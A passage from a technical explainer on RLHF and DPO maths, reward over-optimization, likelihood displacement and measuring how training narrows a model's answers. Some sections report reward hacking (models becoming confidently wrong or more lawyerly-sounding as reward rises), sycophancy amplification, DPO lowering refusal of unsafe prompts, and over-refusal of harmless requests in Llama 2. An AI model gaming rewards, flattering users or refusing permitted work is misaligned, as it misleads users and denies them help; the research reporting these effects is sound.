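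To find the best possible π for a given prompt, define a new distribution by multiplying each answer's reference probability by e^(r/β) and rescaling:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) e^(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities sum to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(y) = β log π*(y) − β log π_ref(y) + β log Z

Substituting this for the reward in the objective cancels the terms in π_ref and leaves

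J(π) = β log Z − β × KL(π ‖ π*)

Z doesn't depend on π, and a KL divergence is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so J is highest when π = π*. *Reward Budgeting Reduces Premature Convergence in Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives this proof. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) interprets the result as a generalised Bayesian update, with the reference model as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

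Suppose good answers have a reward of 1, bad answers a reward of 0, and 10% of the reference model's answers are good. The optimum then depends on β as follows:

| 1/β | Good answers | Variance p(1 − p) | KL divergence (nats) | Ten draws all good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (reference model) | 10% | 0.09 | 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 23% | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0% |
| 3 | 69% | 0.21 | 1.00 | 2% |
| 5 | 94% | 0.05 | 1.96 | 56% |

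RLHF can therefore increase the variance before reducing it. The variance peaks when half the answers are good, which happens at 1/β = 2.2 in this example. A developer who measured only the variance at 1/β = 3 would see that it had more than doubled and miss that good answers had become seven times as common. If most answers are good from the start, the variance only shrinks. The model that answers the ibuprofen question well 60% of the time would do so 80% of the time at 1/β = 1 and 97% at 1/β = 3.

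Answers with equal rewards keep their relative proportions, so in this example the good answers remain as varied as before. When rewards differ, the odds between two answers a and b change by a simple factor:

π*(a) / π*(b) = π_ref(a) / π_ref(b) × e^((r_a − r_b)/β)

*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (Li and Liu, 2026) uses this ratio to explain why a model's behaviour can seem to change suddenly. An answer that starts out 1,000 times less likely than another overtakes it only once its reward advantage divided by β exceeds 6.9.

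Best-of-N nearly fits the same formula. Sessa and colleagues show that the matching reward is essentially the logarithm of an answer's percentile among the reference model's answers, with β = 1/(N − 1). Moving an answer from the 1st percentile to the 10th adds 2.3 to this reward, but moving it from the 50th to the 100th adds only 0.7. Best-of-N therefore does more to avoid bad answers than to find excellent ones.

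### Where real training departs from the formula

An answer with zero probability under the reference model has zero probability at the optimum, however high its reward. Language models give almost all text a nonzero probability, so the practical question is whether training ever samples the answer.

*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi et al., 2026) tested this by rewarding models for producing one particular film quotation, with no credit for a near miss.

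| Model | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 3.52% | 99.9% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% | 10.0% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31% | 0.71% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.00% | 0.00% |

According to the formula, a small enough β could raise even a 0.31% rate to nearly 100%. In the experiment, however, the smaller models produced the quotation too rarely to learn much from it. Giving partial credit for similar text raised Qwen3-1.7B's final rate to nearly 50%.

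The researchers found the same effect on a competition mathematics problem that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 3.9% of the time. Rewarding only the correct final answer raised this to 10%, whereas giving credit for intermediate steps raised it to 92%. There is therefore no fixed probability above which training succeeds, since 3.5% was enough for the quotation and 3.9% was not enough for the mathematics problem. Each experiment had a single target, so these figures are a poor guide to training on thousands of prompts. (Whether such gains amount to new ability is a separate question.)

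The formula also treats each prompt separately. A real model uses the same parameters for all prompts, so training on one can improve or worsen its answers to others. And common algorithms only approximate the objective. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the standard choice in early RLHF, limits how much each update can change the model. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) draws a group of answers to each prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

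*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Mroueh, 2025) calculates the effect of this division when the reward is 0 or 1. If 10% of answers succeed, each success gets a weight of +3 and each failure −0.33. If 90% succeed, the weights are +0.33 and −3. Training therefore shifts from mostly reinforcing rare successes early on to mostly discouraging rare failures later, which is what a developer who wants consistency needs.

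Mroueh also derived how the success rate changes if each round of training reaches its optimum. With β = 1, a rate of 10% rises to 76%, falls to 53%, and settles at about 45%. The simple formula gives 23% for the same β, so values of β are not comparable between algorithms.

Training may also stop well short of the optimum. For Llama 2's PPO stage, Touvron and colleagues rescaled the rewards and set β to 0.01 or 0.005, depending on model size. At the optimum for a β of 0.01, a one-point difference in reward would multiply the odds between two answers by e^100. But the team used tests on held-out prompts to decide when to stop, and stopped after 200 to 400 updates, so the stopping point probably did more than β to limit how far the model moved.

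The path training takes can also affect quality. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) examines periodically replacing the reference model with the current model during training. By the formula, optimising k times this way gives the same result as dividing β by k. In the experiments, the reward model's scores matched this prediction, but the true reward was significantly higher with the replacements than with a lower β.

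### How the distribution of scores changed in Llama 2

Llama 2's answers generally got higher reward scores over successive RLHF versions than they had after SFT, and the worst answers gradually disappeared. Touvron and colleagues say this happened because the reward model quickly learned to give low scores to the kind of poor answer that SFT had taught Llama 2 to imitate.

To study safety more closely, the team trained six versions with different amounts of safety data, from none to about 100,000 examples, and kept the helpfulness data fixed at about 900,000 examples. As the safety data increased, the average safety score rose and the tail of very unsafe answers gradually disappeared, while the average helpfulness score held steady.

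Models trained with more safety data refused harmless requests more often, a harm that didn't show up in that average. These refusals remained rare on ordinary prompts, at about 0.05%, but were much more common on 210 harmless prompts that the team had chosen because they sounded dangerous. One example was a request for a recipe for a sweet called Christmas Crack.

For someone who needs dependable answers, getting rid of the worst ones matters more than raising the average. But the safety results pool answers to many prompts, so they show that very unsafe answers became rarer overall, but not how much repeated answers to the same prompt still varied.

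The scores also came from Meta's own reward models, which the chat model had been trained to satisfy. With GPT-4 as the judge, the final version's win rate against ChatGPT was lower than the reward models' estimate, though still above 60%. Human raters preferred the largest Llama 2 chat model to ChatGPT on 36% of prompts and rated 31.5% as ties, so the two were about equal.

RLHF also changed the best temperature for generating candidates. For an RLHF version of Llama 2, the highest rewards among 10 to 100 samples came at temperatures of 1.2 to 1.3, probably because training had concentrated the model's probabilities and it needed a higher temperature to produce different candidates. The Llama 2 team concluded that developers need to readjust the temperature as training proceeds. Otherwise they may underestimate how good the model's best answers are.

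### How reward errors make a model dependably wrong

RLHF makes high-scoring answers more common whether or not they deserve their scores. Return to the reward model that overrates the 1% of ibuprofen replies citing an invented study. Suppose it gives those replies a reward of 2, the 60% that are good a reward of 1, and the other 39% a reward of 0. The optimum changes with β as follows:

| 1/β | Average reward | Good replies | Replies citing the invented study |
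|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 | 60% | 1% |
| 1 | 0.85 | 78% | 4% |
| 2 | 1.03 | 83% | 10% |
| 3 | 1.22 | 73% | 24% |
| 5 | 1.71 | 29% | 71% |
| 7 | 1.95 | 5% | 95% |

The average reward rises throughout, but the share of good replies peaks and then falls sharply. At 1/β = 7 the model is very consistent and almost always wrong. Researchers call this reward over-optimization.

Errors in the reward are dangerous when they favour particular kinds of bad answer. Other errors can be harmless. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a reward model that overrates every answer by the same amount but still ranks the answers correctly.

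Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse one such error. Sycophancy means agreeing with a user's false belief, for instance by confirming that ibuprofen is harmless because the user seems to think so. Let p be the share of the reference model's replies that are sycophantic. At the optimum, this share changes by

p(1 − p) × (m₁ − m₀) / Z

where m₁ is the average of e^(r/β) over sycophantic replies and m₀ is the average over the others.

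When β is small, the exponential gives far more weight to the highest rewards, so a few extremely overrated replies can make m₁ larger than m₀ even if sycophantic replies score lower on average. Likewise, in the ibuprofen table, the replies that aren't good have an average reward of only 0.05, but they come to dominate because of the 1% that score 2.

The factor p(1 − p) measures how much the original model's behaviour varies. If the SFT model almost never agrees with a false belief, a biased reward has little agreement to amplify, but if it agrees about half the time, the same bias can change its behaviour a lot. RLHF can therefore help or harm an inconsistent SFT model the most, depending on whether the reward model is good or biased.

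Shapira and colleagues trace the bias to annotators who prefer replies that agree with the user. In their experiments, the reward favoured agreement on a substantial share of prompts. They propose subtracting a penalty for agreement from the reward, just large enough to stop sycophancy from rising above its original level.

*Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a severe case of over-optimization. GRPO training raised a legal model's reward, but its accuracy on 320 held-out questions fell by 43 percentage points. The model got 141 questions wrong that it had answered correctly before training, and fixed only 4 of its earlier mistakes. Its answers became 86 words longer and gained citations and legal jargon. A measure of how lawyerly they looked rose from 0.84 to 0.98, so a client could easily have found the worse model more convincing.

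How far a developer can safely push depends partly on how much preference data the reward model has seen. In 2023 Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton used a fixed reward model in place of human judges and trained others to imitate it. As they optimised against the imitations, the true reward at first rose with the square root of the KL divergence and later fell. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, added the amount of data to this picture. If true rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, they prove that

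gain in true reward ≤ σ √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2qM)))

where K is the KL divergence from the reference model, M is the number of comparisons, and q is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The limit from K comes from a standard inequality, which holds for every positive number t:

gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2

Choosing t = √(2K)/σ minimizes the right side, giving σ√(2K). The other limit applies because only the comparisons provide information about which answers are better. Once K exceeds the logarithm in the formula, moving further from the reference model can't raise this ceiling and risks over-optimization.

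Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the judge and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons (M). The best achievable gain grew roughly with the square root of log M, so increasing M 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, raises the gain by only about 40%. A plain logarithm fitted some of the results almost as well, so the exact form remains uncertain. The researchers optimised by selecting or reweighting existing answers, so the result still needs testing in models trained with RLHF.

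New comparisons help because a reward model becomes less accurate on answers unlike those it was trained on. Meta collected new comparisons every week, using the latest versions of Llama 2. The team also checked progress against a second, more general reward model and saw no sign of over-optimization. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that retraining the reward model on new feedback slows over-optimization, but that each round brings a smaller gain.

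As with SFT, a developer can watch for the problem by having people grade samples from several saved versions of the model without seeing the reward scores. If the reward keeps rising while the grades fall, the developer should return to an earlier version and collect new comparisons that include the answers the reward model overrated.

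## Using DPO to favour better answers over worse ones

DPO learns from a fixed set of pairs, each with a chosen and a rejected answer to the same prompt. This avoids the most resource-intensive parts of RLHF, which are the reward model and generating new answers during training. Unlike SFT, DPO directly lowers the probability of rejected answers, which should make the model more consistent. In practice, the result depends heavily on the pairs, and DPO can even make the chosen answers less likely.

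### From the RLHF optimum to the DPO loss

The derivation starts from the formula for the RLHF optimum, π*, rearranged to give the reward:

r(y) = β log(π*(y) / π_ref(y)) + β log Z

An answer's reward is therefore β times the log of how many times more likely the optimal model makes it than the reference model does, plus a term that depends on the normalising constant Z. Computing Z would mean summing over every possible answer to the prompt, which is impractical.

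Comparisons remove the need for it. In the Bradley–Terry model, the chance that a person prefers answer w to answer l depends only on r(w) − r(l). Both answers have the same prompt and so the same Z, which cancels:

r(w) − r(l) = β log(π*(w) / π_ref(w)) − β log(π*(l) / π_ref(l))

Now replace the unknown π* with π, the model in training, and call the right-hand side the margin, m. The model then predicts that a person would choose w with probability σ(m) = 1 / (1 + e^−m). DPO makes the recorded choices as probable as possible by minimising

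loss = −log σ(m)

averaged over the pairs. This is the usual loss for training a reward model, with β log(π/π_ref) in place of the score. *Direct Preference Optimization* calls this quantity the implicit reward. The paper also proves that, under mild assumptions, the substitution loses nothing: for every reward function there is a language model whose implicit reward ranks answers identically and predicts the same choices.

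### What a training step changes

Each step of gradient descent moves the model's parameters in the direction

β × σ(−m) × [∇ log π(w) − ∇ log π(l)]

The bracketed term raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to that of the rejected one. The weight σ(−m) is the probability that the model currently gives to the rejected answer being the better one. It is 0.95 when m is −3 and 0.05 when m is 3, so training gives the most weight to pairs that the model ranks wrongly. *Direct Preference Optimization* reports that training without this weight could make the model's text degenerate.

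The ranking here is by implicit reward, which measures change since the start of training. The margin m therefore starts at zero and every pair starts with a weight of 0.5, however far apart the raw probabilities are. Suppose the reference model gives a flat "Yes" a probability of 0.2 and a particular careful reply about ibuprofen 0.0006, a ratio of 333 to 1. With β = 1, by the time m reaches 3, the ratio has fallen by a factor of 20 and the weight has dropped to 0.05, but "Yes" is still 17 times as likely as the careful reply. Zhang and Ranganath cite earlier work showing that DPO has a limited ability to reverse such rankings.

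### Three models with the same loss

With enough comparisons covering all possible answers, DPO has the same optimum as RLHF, so it can narrow the spread of answers in the same way. But real datasets cover a tiny fraction of the possible answers, and for each comparison the loss depends only on the difference between the two answers' log-probabilities, measured relative to the reference model.

In this example, a prompt has three possible answers, two of which are in the training pair. The table shows the reference model and three models that DPO might produce with β = 1. The last two columns give the share of good answers, assuming the chosen answer is good and the rejected one is bad.

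| Model | Chosen | Rejected | Unseen | Loss | Good, if the unseen answer is good | Good, if it is bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.69 | 70% | 30% |
| A | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.18 | 90% | 50% |
| B | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.18 | 95% | 25% |
| C | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.94 | 0.18 | 99% | 5% |

In A, B and C the chosen answer is five times as likely as the rejected one, so the margin is log 5 and the loss is log 1.2, or 0.18. But in B and C the chosen answer is less likely than it was before training.

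We cannot tell from the spread which of these has happened. If the unseen answer is bad, the variance p(1 − p) falls from 0.21 to 0.19 in B and to 0.05 in C, even though the model gets worse in both. In A, the variance rises to 0.25 although the model gets better.

If a model had a separate, freely adjustable score for each answer, DPO would always raise the chosen answer's score. In an example with three answers, gradient descent from the reference model would reach a loss of 0.18 at probabilities of 0.56, 0.11 and 0.33. Real models use the same parameters for every answer, so a training step that widens the gap between two answers' scores also changes the scores of others.

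### Likelihood displacement

*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "likelihood displacement" for when chosen answers become less probable while the loss improves. It calls the displacement benign if the answers that become more probable are about as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

To find the cause, they reduced the task to having a model read a statement and say in one word whether it agreed. After a round of SFT on the preferred words, they applied DPO to one prompt with one pair of words. The table gives the largest fall during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

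| Model | Trained to prefer | Probability of the preferred word | Words of different meaning that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.03 | none notable |

In the last row, the probability went to harmless variant spellings, such as "yes" without a capital. When the two words had similar meanings, it often went to a word with the opposite meaning.

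A simplified example shows how this can happen. A language model scores each word by how well its vector matches the context's vector. Suppose these vectors lie on a line from disagreement to agreement, with Never at −2, No at −1 and Yes at +1. Training the model to prefer No to Never pushes the context in the direction of their difference, −1 − (−2) = +1, which is towards agreement. If No, Never and Yes start with probabilities of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05, and training moves the context by 2, the probabilities become 0.25, 0.002 and 0.75. No is now 133 times as likely as Never, up from 18, so the loss has fallen, but the model usually answers Yes.

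For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derived a similarity score from the model's internal vectors, called the CHES score. Let H_w and H_l be the sums of those vectors over the chosen and rejected answers. Then

CHES = H_w · H_l − |H_w|²

Researchers trained models on groups of 512 answer pairs from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, each from a different part of the CHES ranking. The chosen answers lost more probability in groups with higher CHES scores and gained probability in the lowest-scoring groups. Similarity of wording, measured by edit distance, did not predict the losses.

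The most worrying result is that using DPO to favour refusals can make a model refuse unsafe prompts less often. The researchers had Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2B-IT write two answers to each unsafe prompt, then used DPO to favour refusals. Llama's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma's from 80.5% to 54.8%. For more than 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals, so most of the training taught the model to prefer one refusal to another. Refusal rates also fell when the researchers trained only on pairs in which both answers were harmful.

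Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores prevented the drop and raised the refusal rate. Adding an SFT term on the chosen answers also prevented the drop, but raised the refusal rate less. Razin and colleagues acknowledge that DPO has improved general instruction-following in many models, so catastrophic displacement is probably not the usual outcome.

Researchers still regard displacement as a serious problem. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) links it to pairs with a weak or ambiguous preference. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) reports that the probabilities of both answers tend to fall towards zero, as in model C, and looks for losses that resist this. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) adds a term that conserves the pair's total probability. In the three-answer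 example, this would keep the total at 0.60, as only model A in the table does. Probability would then not move to the unseen answer, but if that answer is bad, half of model A's answers are still bad.

Another approach is to weaken the push against the rejected answer. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) does this based on the pair's current probabilities, so that the signal to raise the chosen answer's probability persists. However, weakening this push may make the model generalise less well. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) separates what DPO learns from chosen answers from what it learns from rejected ones, and suggests that the rejected answers help DPO generalise better than SFT.

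A developer can detect displacement with little extra work by recording the probability of the chosen answers separately from their margin over the rejected ones. If that probability falls, the developer can sample and grade new answers to see whether probability has shifted to harmful ones.

### Whether preference tuning steadies the scores

Song and colleagues compared Llama-3-8B-Instruct with published versions of it trained with DPO or one of five related methods: KTO, IPO, ORPO, RDPO and SimPO. KTO trains on single answers labelled good or bad. SimPO drops the reference model and averages the answer's log-probability over its length.

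After this training, the standard deviation of scores across sampled runs fell on AlpacaEval, MMLU, GSM8K and HumanEval. But the scores themselves did not always improve. KTO and SimPO lowered them on MMLU, and SimPO barely improved them on MixEval. Song and colleagues suggest that the smaller deviations may reflect less varied answers, which could be true of a model that consistently gives wrong answers.

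The comparison provides little evidence about the step from SFT to DPO, because Meta had already applied preference training to Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Any large narrowing at that stage would have happened before the experiment began. The deviations also measure variation between whole benchmark runs, not between repeated answers to one prompt, and part of the fall on GSM8K could come from whatever made the starting figure suspiciously high. A cleaner test would be to apply DPO to a copy of an SFT model and grade many answers per prompt from both models.

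### Which pairs to use

In the original recipe, the SFT model generates both answers and people compare them. These pairs contain the model's own typical mistakes, which a developer who wants consistency needs to suppress. The model has little to unlearn from a rejected answer that it would almost never write. If the pairs come from elsewhere, *Direct Preference Optimization* recommends first fine-tuning the reference model on the chosen answers to bring it closer to the data.

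However, pairs of answers from the model itself can be too similar, as the refusal experiment showed. Razin and colleagues also trained on human-labelled answers from a varied set of other models and found no displacement. Where the answers come from therefore matters less than whether the two in a pair differ in the quality the developer cares about.

Drawing more candidates makes such pairs easier to find. If 60% of a model's ibuprofen replies are good, two draws include both a good and a bad reply 48% of the time. Four draws include at least one of each 84% of the time, and eight draws do so 98% of the time. The developer can then pair the best candidate with the worst, or with a random one.

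Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, analysed how many candidate answers, N, to draw. A larger N widens the gap in quality within each pair, making each comparison a clearer signal. But it also leaves middling answers out of the data, so the model learns less about how to rank them. Pukdee et al. recommend a larger N when labels are scarce and a smaller one when generating answers is the main constraint. They studied reward models, but the advice plausibly carries over to DPO, which fits its implicit reward with the same kind of loss.

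Very easy pairs can also cause problems. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) found that, in models that handle both images and text, an obviously bad rejected answer can produce a large, noisy gradient even when the loss is small. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) argues against discarding difficult pairs. Its method keeps them in a curriculum, which orders the data by difficulty. On Llama-3-8B, it outperformed two methods that add a term to the loss to prevent displacement. If a developer has few comparisons, a filter that discards 95% of them may leave too little data.

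For the ibuprofen question, a useful pair might have sound advice as the preferred answer and the same advice with an invented study as the rejected one, since the model gives both kinds of reply. The CHES score, which takes only one pass over the data to compute, can help check whether the model's internal vectors separate the two well enough.

### The size of β and when to stop

A smaller β lets the model move further from the reference. To reach a loss of 0.18, the ratio of chosen to rejected probability must grow by a factor of 5^(1/β), which is 5 at β = 1 and about 10 million at β = 0.1, a common setting. Small changes to each token's probability can produce the larger factor because they multiply over a long answer. Raising the probability of each token by 4% in a 200-token chosen answer, and lowering it by 4% in an equally long rejected one, is roughly enough.

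β also restrains DPO less than it restrains RLHF. In RLHF the penalty applies to whatever the model writes, whereas DPO computes its loss only on the answers in the dataset. If people disagree about a pair, the loss has a minimum at a finite margin: a 73–27 split gives m = 1. But most datasets have one label per pair, and then the loss keeps falling as the margin grows. IPO addresses this with a squared loss that aims for a fixed margin. Since it still depends only on a difference, it doesn't prevent displacement, which Razin and colleagues observed with IPO too.

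The loss is therefore a poor guide to when training should stop. Zhang and Ranganath prove that a lower DPO loss does not necessarily mean a higher win rate, even if all the pairs came from the initial model, because the model's own answers change as it trains. They suggest this explains why stopping after one pass over the data can help. They advise choosing between saved versions by win rate instead.

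### One round or several

A second round of DPO samples new pairs from the updated model, so these pairs can include a previously unseen answer that has gained probability. In model B, the unseen answer has a probability of 0.70, so it would appear in 91% of new pairs. If it is bad, people will reject it whenever it appears beside the chosen answer, and training will lower its probability.

*Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) tested how often the model needs to produce new answers, using tasks with and without checkable answers. Fully online DPO, which draws its pairs from the current model throughout training, performed about as well as GRPO, and both did much better than DPO on a fixed dataset. DPO did nearly as well as the fully online version when the model that writes the answers was updated only occasionally.

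Each round makes useful pairs harder to find, though. Once 90% of the ibuprofen replies are good, two sampled answers will include both a good and a bad one only 18% of the time, and eight will do so 57% of the time. A developer who keeps sampling two answers per prompt will increasingly train on pairs of answers that are similar in quality, the kind of pairs that made Llama stop refusing.

### DPO against RLHF

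In theory, whether DPO or RLHF works better depends on the limits of the reward model and the language model. Shi, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, first assume unlimited comparisons. If the reward model can represent people's true preferences and the language model can represent the ideal distribution of answers, DPO and RLHF perform equally well. If only the language model falls short, RLHF does at least as well as DPO and sometimes better, because it finds the best achievable language model for the true reward. If only the reward model falls short, DPO has the advantage because it doesn't rely on one. If both fall short, either method can do better.

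Small experiments with GPT-2 Large, a 774-million-parameter model, matched these predictions. RLHF beat online DPO when the researchers froze half of the language model's layers, but online DPO did better when they instead trained only the reward model's last block and output layer.

Shi and colleagues argue that the language model is more likely to fall short than the reward model. A reward model only has to score a finished answer, whereas DPO has to adjust the probability of each token, which requires anticipating how good all the possible continuations would be. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* gives a similar explanation, that judging answers can be easier to learn than writing them.

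Limited data adds another disadvantage. Shi and colleagues construct a task with d features, of which only k affect the reward. Leaving out constants and minor factors, they prove for n comparisons that

error of the reward model ≤ √(k log d / n)

error of DPO's implicit reward ≥ d / n

This guarantees an advantage for RLHF only while n is below about d²/(k log d), which is roughly 14,000 comparisons when d = 1,000 and k = 10. Above that, the two bounds no longer determine which method is better. In experiments with 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons, separately trained reward models outperformed DPO's implicit reward as the data shrank.

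RLHF is also harder to carry out well. In Zhang and Ranganath's tests with Pythia-2.8B on one dialogue dataset, answers from RLHF models beat those of the starting model 58% to 67% of the time, well below what the theory predicted. Replacing the learned reward with the judge's own preferences gave win rates of only 44% to 54%, so errors in the reward model were not the main problem. The win rate was much easier to predict from how far training reduced its own loss than from the choice of objective or β. DPO came close to its predicted win rate at larger values of β but fell short at smaller ones.

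Early results favoured DPO. *Direct Preference Optimization* reported that it matched or beat PPO on models of up to 6 billion parameters, though Shi and colleagues point out that PPO had a weak reward model in one comparison. Recent results are mixed. In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Li (2026) trained Qwen 2.5 Instruct models with the same code and prompts, changing only the training method. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K with greedy decoding. The online method is a version of GRPO.

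| Model size | Before | SFT | DPO | SimPO | Online RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 19.6% | 34.0% | 34.0% | 26.1% | 32.5% |
| 1.5 billion | 31.2% | 54.4% | 49.1% | 38.7% | 58.0% |
| 7 billion | 75.8% | 76.4% | 83.9% | 85.8% | not run |

Online training beat DPO by 8.9 points at 1.5 billion parameters, but not at 0.5 billion. SimPO went from the worst of these methods to the best as the models grew. On the harder MATH problems, five methods finished within 0.54 points of one another at 1.5 billion parameters. Part of the GSM8K differences may come from formatting, since before training, a 3-billion-parameter model scored 10.7% under strict answer matching and 62.9% when the grader accepted other formats. The figures also come from greedy decoding, which gives one answer per question, so they don't show which method makes repeated answers more consistent.

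DPO can also beat online training. *Self-Guided Plan Extraction for Instruction-Following Tasks with Goal-Conditional Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used both to train a model that writes plans for another system to carry out. The success rate was 21% with DPO and 18% with GRPO, the online method. The paper attributes this to the task, which is to pick the better of several plans, but a three-point gap could easily be noise.

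Li also compared 20 variants of DPO, with five runs each, and none significantly beat the original. Li estimated that choosing a different loss makes a difference of about one point, while training online instead of on a fixed dataset makes a difference of about nine. The one-point figure leaves out SimPO, which was 11.5 points worse than DPO in that comparison, and at 7 billion parameters the preference methods differed by up to 5.6 points. Even so, if a DPO model still gives uneven answers, the evidence better supports collecting new pairs from the current model than switching to another variant of the loss.

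## Measuring how much each training stage narrows the answers

In most of the cases measured so far, SFT narrowed the model's answers more than the next training stage did. Researchers can compare the stages because a few developers publish the model as it stood after each one. The result conflicts with the account that SFT teaches a model to reproduce the range of its examples and preference training then concentrates probability on the better answers. On that account, most of the narrowing should come after SFT.

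Narrowing here means that a model's answers to one prompt become less varied in wording or meaning, though not necessarily in quality.

### Branching factor

Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measure variety with the branching factor, the effective number of plausible next tokens at each step. It starts from the entropy of a single step,

H = −Σ p log p

where the sum runs over the candidate tokens. The branching factor is the exponential of the average entropy per token:

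B = exp(average H)

Two equally likely tokens give a branching factor of 2, two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give 1.38, and a token that is certain gives 1. A tree that splits into B branches at each of N steps has B^N endpoints, so a branching factor of B over N tokens gives an effective B^N different answers. Even at B = 1.2, a 200-token answer has about 7 quadrillion effective versions, most of which presumably differ only in wording.

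Yang and colleagues sampled 50 answers per prompt from Llama 2 and Llama 3 models, at a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.9. The tasks included exam questions, news articles and stories. Models tuned with SFT and preference training had a branching factor 2 to 5 times lower than their base models. At the start of some answers, tuning reduced it from about 12 to 1.2. Across the Llama models, tuning affected the branching factor more than model size, model generation or the amount of detail in the prompt did.

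The branching factor also tends to fall as an answer goes on, in both base and tuned models. When the researchers replaced the first 30 or 60 tokens of an answer with random ones and let the model continue, the branching factor jumped, then usually fell again as the model's own text accumulated. The decline therefore doesn't depend on tuning, which mainly affects how low the factor starts and how quickly it drops. Longer answers include more of the late, predictable tokens, so a fair comparison between models needs answers of similar length.

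### Sensitivity to decoding settings

If only one or two tokens are plausible at each step, changing the temperature or top-p has little effect. Yang and colleagues tested this on science and mathematics questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam benchmark.

| Model | Temperature 0.6, top-p 0.9 | Temperature 1.0, no truncation | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B, base | 78.0% | 63.5% | 19% |
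| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 78.5% | 75.9% | 3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 54.0% | 37.0% | 31% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 63.0% | 50.5% | 20% |

Tuning reduced the drop at both sizes. The paper's summary reports a drop below 10% for tuned models, but Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct lost a fifth of its accuracy, about as much as the 70-billion-parameter base model. A developer with a small tuned model still has to choose the temperature carefully.

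At the milder setting, the two 70B models had nearly the same average accuracy, but the tuned model was much more consistent. The standard deviation of its single-answer results was 16.4 points, compared with 27.8 for the base model. Yet their branching factors were almost the same, at 1.28 for the tuned model and 1.31 for the base model. Two other Llama models, fine-tuned on long reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, both had a branching factor of 1.23, but the standard deviation was 14.3 points for the larger model and 27.1 for the smaller one.

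One reason for the mismatch is that the branching factor treats all tokens alike. If a model chooses evenly between two synonyms, the factor at that step is 2, even though the choice barely changes the answer's meaning. If the model opens with "Yes" 1% of the time and then gives dangerous advice, the factor at the opening step is only 1.06. Tokenizers also differ between model families, so raw values are comparable only within a family. Measuring consistency still requires grading repeated answers.

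Yang and colleagues also cut off answers from the smaller DeepSeek-trained model at the 25th or 200th token and sampled new endings. Accuracy dropped sharply, which they interpret as a sign that the line of reasoning was already fixed by that point. They advise drawing parallel samples from the start of an answer. But if the beginnings were chosen at random and the sampling settings stayed the same, the new endings should be right as often as the originals on average, so something else in the setup probably contributed to the drop.

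### A few words can narrow a base model

A base model can produce narrow answers without any tuning. Yang and colleagues had the Llama-3-70B base model answer general requests, and the much smaller Llama-3-8B-Instruct supplied one word wherever the base model's most likely next token had a low probability. Most of these insertions came early, and the branching factor then fell quickly, though it fell more slowly on MMLU.

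Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, compared answers from the same model under different prompts. They gave base models the text "Here is a metaphor about time: time is" and sampled 100 completions. Llama 3.1 8B's images for time ranged from a rubber band to a worm. When they put "Sure! Happy to help." before the text, 87% of its completions called time a river. With the same opening, OLMo 3 7B called time a thief in 85% of its completions, and Qwen3 8B did so in 76%. Completions were less concentrated on other topics. For example, the most common image for nostalgia appeared in 16% to 31% of completions, depending on the model.

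Both groups conclude that the narrow distribution already exists in the base model, and that tuning makes the model use it by default. This fits the results on how often base models already produce good answers. But the explanation is incomplete. The favourite image for a topic sometimes changed between the Llama base model and Meta's tuned version, so tuning also affects which of several possible images becomes the favourite.

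### SFT against preference training

Yang and colleagues compared training stages using OLMo-2, an open model family whose developers released a version from each stage. The models continued stories from 11 plots.

| Model | Fall in branching factor at SFT | Fall at DPO |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 7B | 42.3% | 20.5% |
| OLMo-2 13B | 14.9% | 25.6% |

Neither stage always narrows the answers more, because their order reverses with model size. With only one training run per size and few plots, it is hard to tell whether size, the training recipe or chance caused the reversal.

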